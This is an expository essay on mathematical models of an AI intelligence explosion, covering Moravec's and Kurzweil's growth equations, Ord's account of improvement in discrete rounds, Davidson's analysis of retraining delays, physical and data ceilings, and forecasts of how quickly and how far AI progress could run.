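The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still make knowledge infinite in a finite time. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total computing power. If that power is proportional to existing knowledge, growth is exponential. If knowledge increases both the speed of each computer and the number of computers, total power grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite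 time, which Moravec had not expected.

Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the cases in between. If x starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x^((n+1)/n), it becomes infinite at time n. That takes 1 unit of time with an exponent of 2, 10 units with an exponent of 1.1, and 100 units with an exponent of 1.01. The infinity disappears only when the exponent falls to exactly 1.

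The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred dA/dt = A·log A, which lies in the narrow gap between exponential and singular growth. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes his reasoning that a network's value to each of its n users grows as the logarithm of n, so its total value grows as n·log n. If the logarithm of A doubles every year under this equation, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it has 1,025 digits but is still finite.

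Kurzweil also argued that a finite world can't contain infinite knowledge. This is a good reason to expect every singular model to fail eventually, but not a reason to prefer A·log A to a steeper curve that runs into a ceiling. Sandberg found a further weakness in an earlier Kurzweil model, which assumes that computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of knowledge. If knowledge also helped to increase those resources, the infinity would return.

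### Improvement in rounds

In these models, improvement is continuous, so every gain immediately speeds up further research. Ord objects that real improvement comes in rounds. Developers find better methods and build a system that uses them, and only then is that system a better researcher. He compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker thirty metres apart. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps, though they are often too short to hear. In AI, a round can last months or years.

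Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A². If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If instead each round takes one unit of time and adds A², A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large.

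If the first round of self-improvement lasts six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. The level of intelligence then becomes infinite by the end of the year, even if each round adds only one point.

The rounds also have to shorten fast enough. If the nth round lasts 1/n years, a million rounds take only about 14 years, but the total time for all the rounds is infinite. Under Ord's theorem, growth is singular exactly when the rounds take a finite total time and the gains add up to an infinite amount. The table shows how the theorem applies to four cases.

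| Length of the nth round, in years | Effect of the nth round | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds A² | No |
| 1/n | Multiplies A by 2^A | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | Adds 1/n | Yes, after about 101 years |
| 1/2^n | Adds 1 | Yes, after 1 year |

A slight difference in how quickly rounds shorten can thus outweigh an astronomical difference in what each round achieves.

Generation time, the length of a round, is easy to confuse with doubling time. If an AI improves once a year, first by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, its average doubling time falls from twelve months to six months, then three months, then six weeks. Every round still takes a year, but someone who saw only the doubling times might wrongly predict that progress was about to become infinite.

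Measuring how long each round of self-improvement takes would help, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report these times. But the figures could not prove or rule out an explosion, and neither can returns to research measured over a finite period. If rounds have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, later rounds could keep halving, so that the whole series ends after two years, or they could never take less than 1.5 months.

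### How short can a round get?

The feedback loops in AI development differ in length. By Ord's estimates, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, improving how developers pretrain models takes months, and improving the software around a finished model can take seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones keep going. Experiments also cause delays that faster thinking can't remove.

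The speed of progress depends heavily on how short a round of self-improvement can be. If every round doubles efficiency, then in a year quarterly rounds multiply it by 16, monthly rounds by about 4,000, and weekly rounds by 4.5 quadrillion.

Training is the delay researchers have studied most closely. Tom Davidson examined it in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a research note he describes as rough. At the time, training took about three months of the one to two years between major releases.

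Under his central assumptions, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles without retraining, and six times with it. Developers normally use more efficient algorithms to train a more capable model, but they can instead use a doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable one with half the computation, in half the time. Five doublings make research twice as fast and the sixth halves the training time, so the whole cycle takes half as long. Retraining therefore makes acceleration take only about 20 per cent longer. It would matter more if the pace otherwise doubled with every doubling of efficiency, because retraining would then raise the number of doublings needed from one to two.

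In this calculation, training runs shorten without limit, as Ord's theorem requires for singular growth. After ten halvings, a 100-day run would take less than two and a half hours. Davidson notes that his result depends on spreading training over enough chips at once. Some training steps have to happen one after another, so the halving will probably stop at some point.

He also built a spreadsheet model in which AI suddenly takes over all AI research while training runs are still long. Half of the compute is used to search for better algorithms, and the other half to continue training the AI with them. After 60 days, each training operation achieves as much as four did at the start. But the AI's total effective training has grown by only 60 per cent, because most of it still comes from the original run. The table shows how long the model takes to reach infinity.

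| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Efficiency initially doubles every 1.4 months in the top row and every two weeks in the bottom row.

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if it lasts 30. These delays are much larger than 20 per cent because developers in the spreadsheet have no time to shorten their training runs in advance. AI has so far taken over research gradually, which fits the 20 per cent estimate better, but that estimate also requires developers to use some of their efficiency gains for faster training. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish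 within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter, or AI can improve a great deal without retraining, for example through better use of tools or more efficient inference.

### Ceilings on software and hardware

Self-improvement stops once nothing is left to improve, however short each round is. Ord points out that this could happen at more than one point, so two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels of ability. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible algorithm on the same hardware, and the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world.

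The physical limits on computing are far off. Kurzweil (2005), in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated that a one-kilogram computer could perform 10^42 calculations per second, ten thousand trillion times his estimate for all human brains combined. His estimate for the whole universe was about 10^90. But Sandberg notes that even at the speed of light, the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time, so exponential growth in physical resources has to end.

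Forethought estimates that effective compute could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, if AI improves software, chip technology and chip production together. That is about 66 to 100 doublings, which would take about 5.5 to 8.3 years at one doubling a month.

Progress could stop much earlier for lack of good training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that software progress doesn't need a growing quantity of data, since it partly consists of learning the same skills from less data, but that it does need better data. Developers now get this from human sources, such as good online writing, expert demonstrations and human-written software. An AI that surpasses people in every field will have to produce better data itself. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning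 can already produce data of superhuman quality. This answer is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results.

Self-improvement could also go wrong before it reaches any of these limits. *What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that repeated modifications can damage a system's existing abilities, and that unreliable feedback can misdirect later improvements.

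### Forecasts of size and speed

Davidson and Houlden estimated how large a software intelligence explosion would be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assume that AI has fully automated AI research and that the supply of chips stays fixed. Their simulations vary three quantities:

- the initial jump in the speed of software progress, between 2-fold and 32-fold
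- the returns to research, r, between 0.4 and 3.6
- the distance to the limits of software, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency.

They conclude that software alone would probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and they put the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20 per cent. A "year of progress" here means the recent yearly gain from better software and more compute combined. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain and ten years is a ten-billionfold gain.

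The ceiling on efficiency has a large effect on the size of the explosion but very little on when it happens, as the earlier example with r at 1.2 shows. In that example, the first doubling of efficiency took six months and the whole series took about four and a half years. An eightfold initial jump shortens the whole series to about seven months. Efficiency then reaches the lowest ceiling, a millionfold increase, in just over six months, and rises another ten orders of magnitude to the highest ceiling in the few weeks that remain.

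The end of this example is unrealistic because the twentieth doubling would take two and a half days and the fifty-third about 80 minutes, much less time than any current training run for a leading model takes. If r is well below 1, progress speeds up suddenly when AI takes over the research and then slows down.

The distance to the limits is the weakest of the three inputs. To estimate it, Davidson asked various people how far AI could improve beyond the human brain's efficiency, and had others review the answers. In reply to a reader, he called the result especially speculative and agreed that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The probabilities of 60 and 20 per cent are best read as informed guesses.

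### From acceleration to saturation

Ord combines the limits on speed and on level into a plausible sequence. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement takes less time and growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster, machine-driven pace. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches a ceiling. This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by about the same factor. If that factor kept rising, growth could stay faster than exponential even with rounds of fixed length.

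A minimum time per round of self-improvement rules out infinite growth but does not necessarily prevent a very fast explosion. Suppose that each round makes AI ten times as efficient and that the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the last until they reach a minimum of one month. If progress doesn't slow near the ceiling, the first four rounds take 22.5 months and make AI ten thousand times as efficient. The remaining eight take eight months and bring a further hundred-millionfold gain. If rounds could keep halving, all twelve would take just under two years, so the one-month minimum delays reaching the ceiling by only about six and a half months. With a minimum of three months, about the length of a training run in 2025, all twelve rounds would take four years.

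The slowdown near the ceiling could come with little warning. In the simplest model, logistic growth, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that AI has reached. AI improves at 99 per cent of its full rate when it is at one per cent of the ceiling, at half the full rate when it is halfway there, and at a tenth when it is nine-tenths of the way. If the full rate is tenfold a month, AI goes from one per cent of the ceiling to half of it in about two months, and reaches 99 per cent about two months later.
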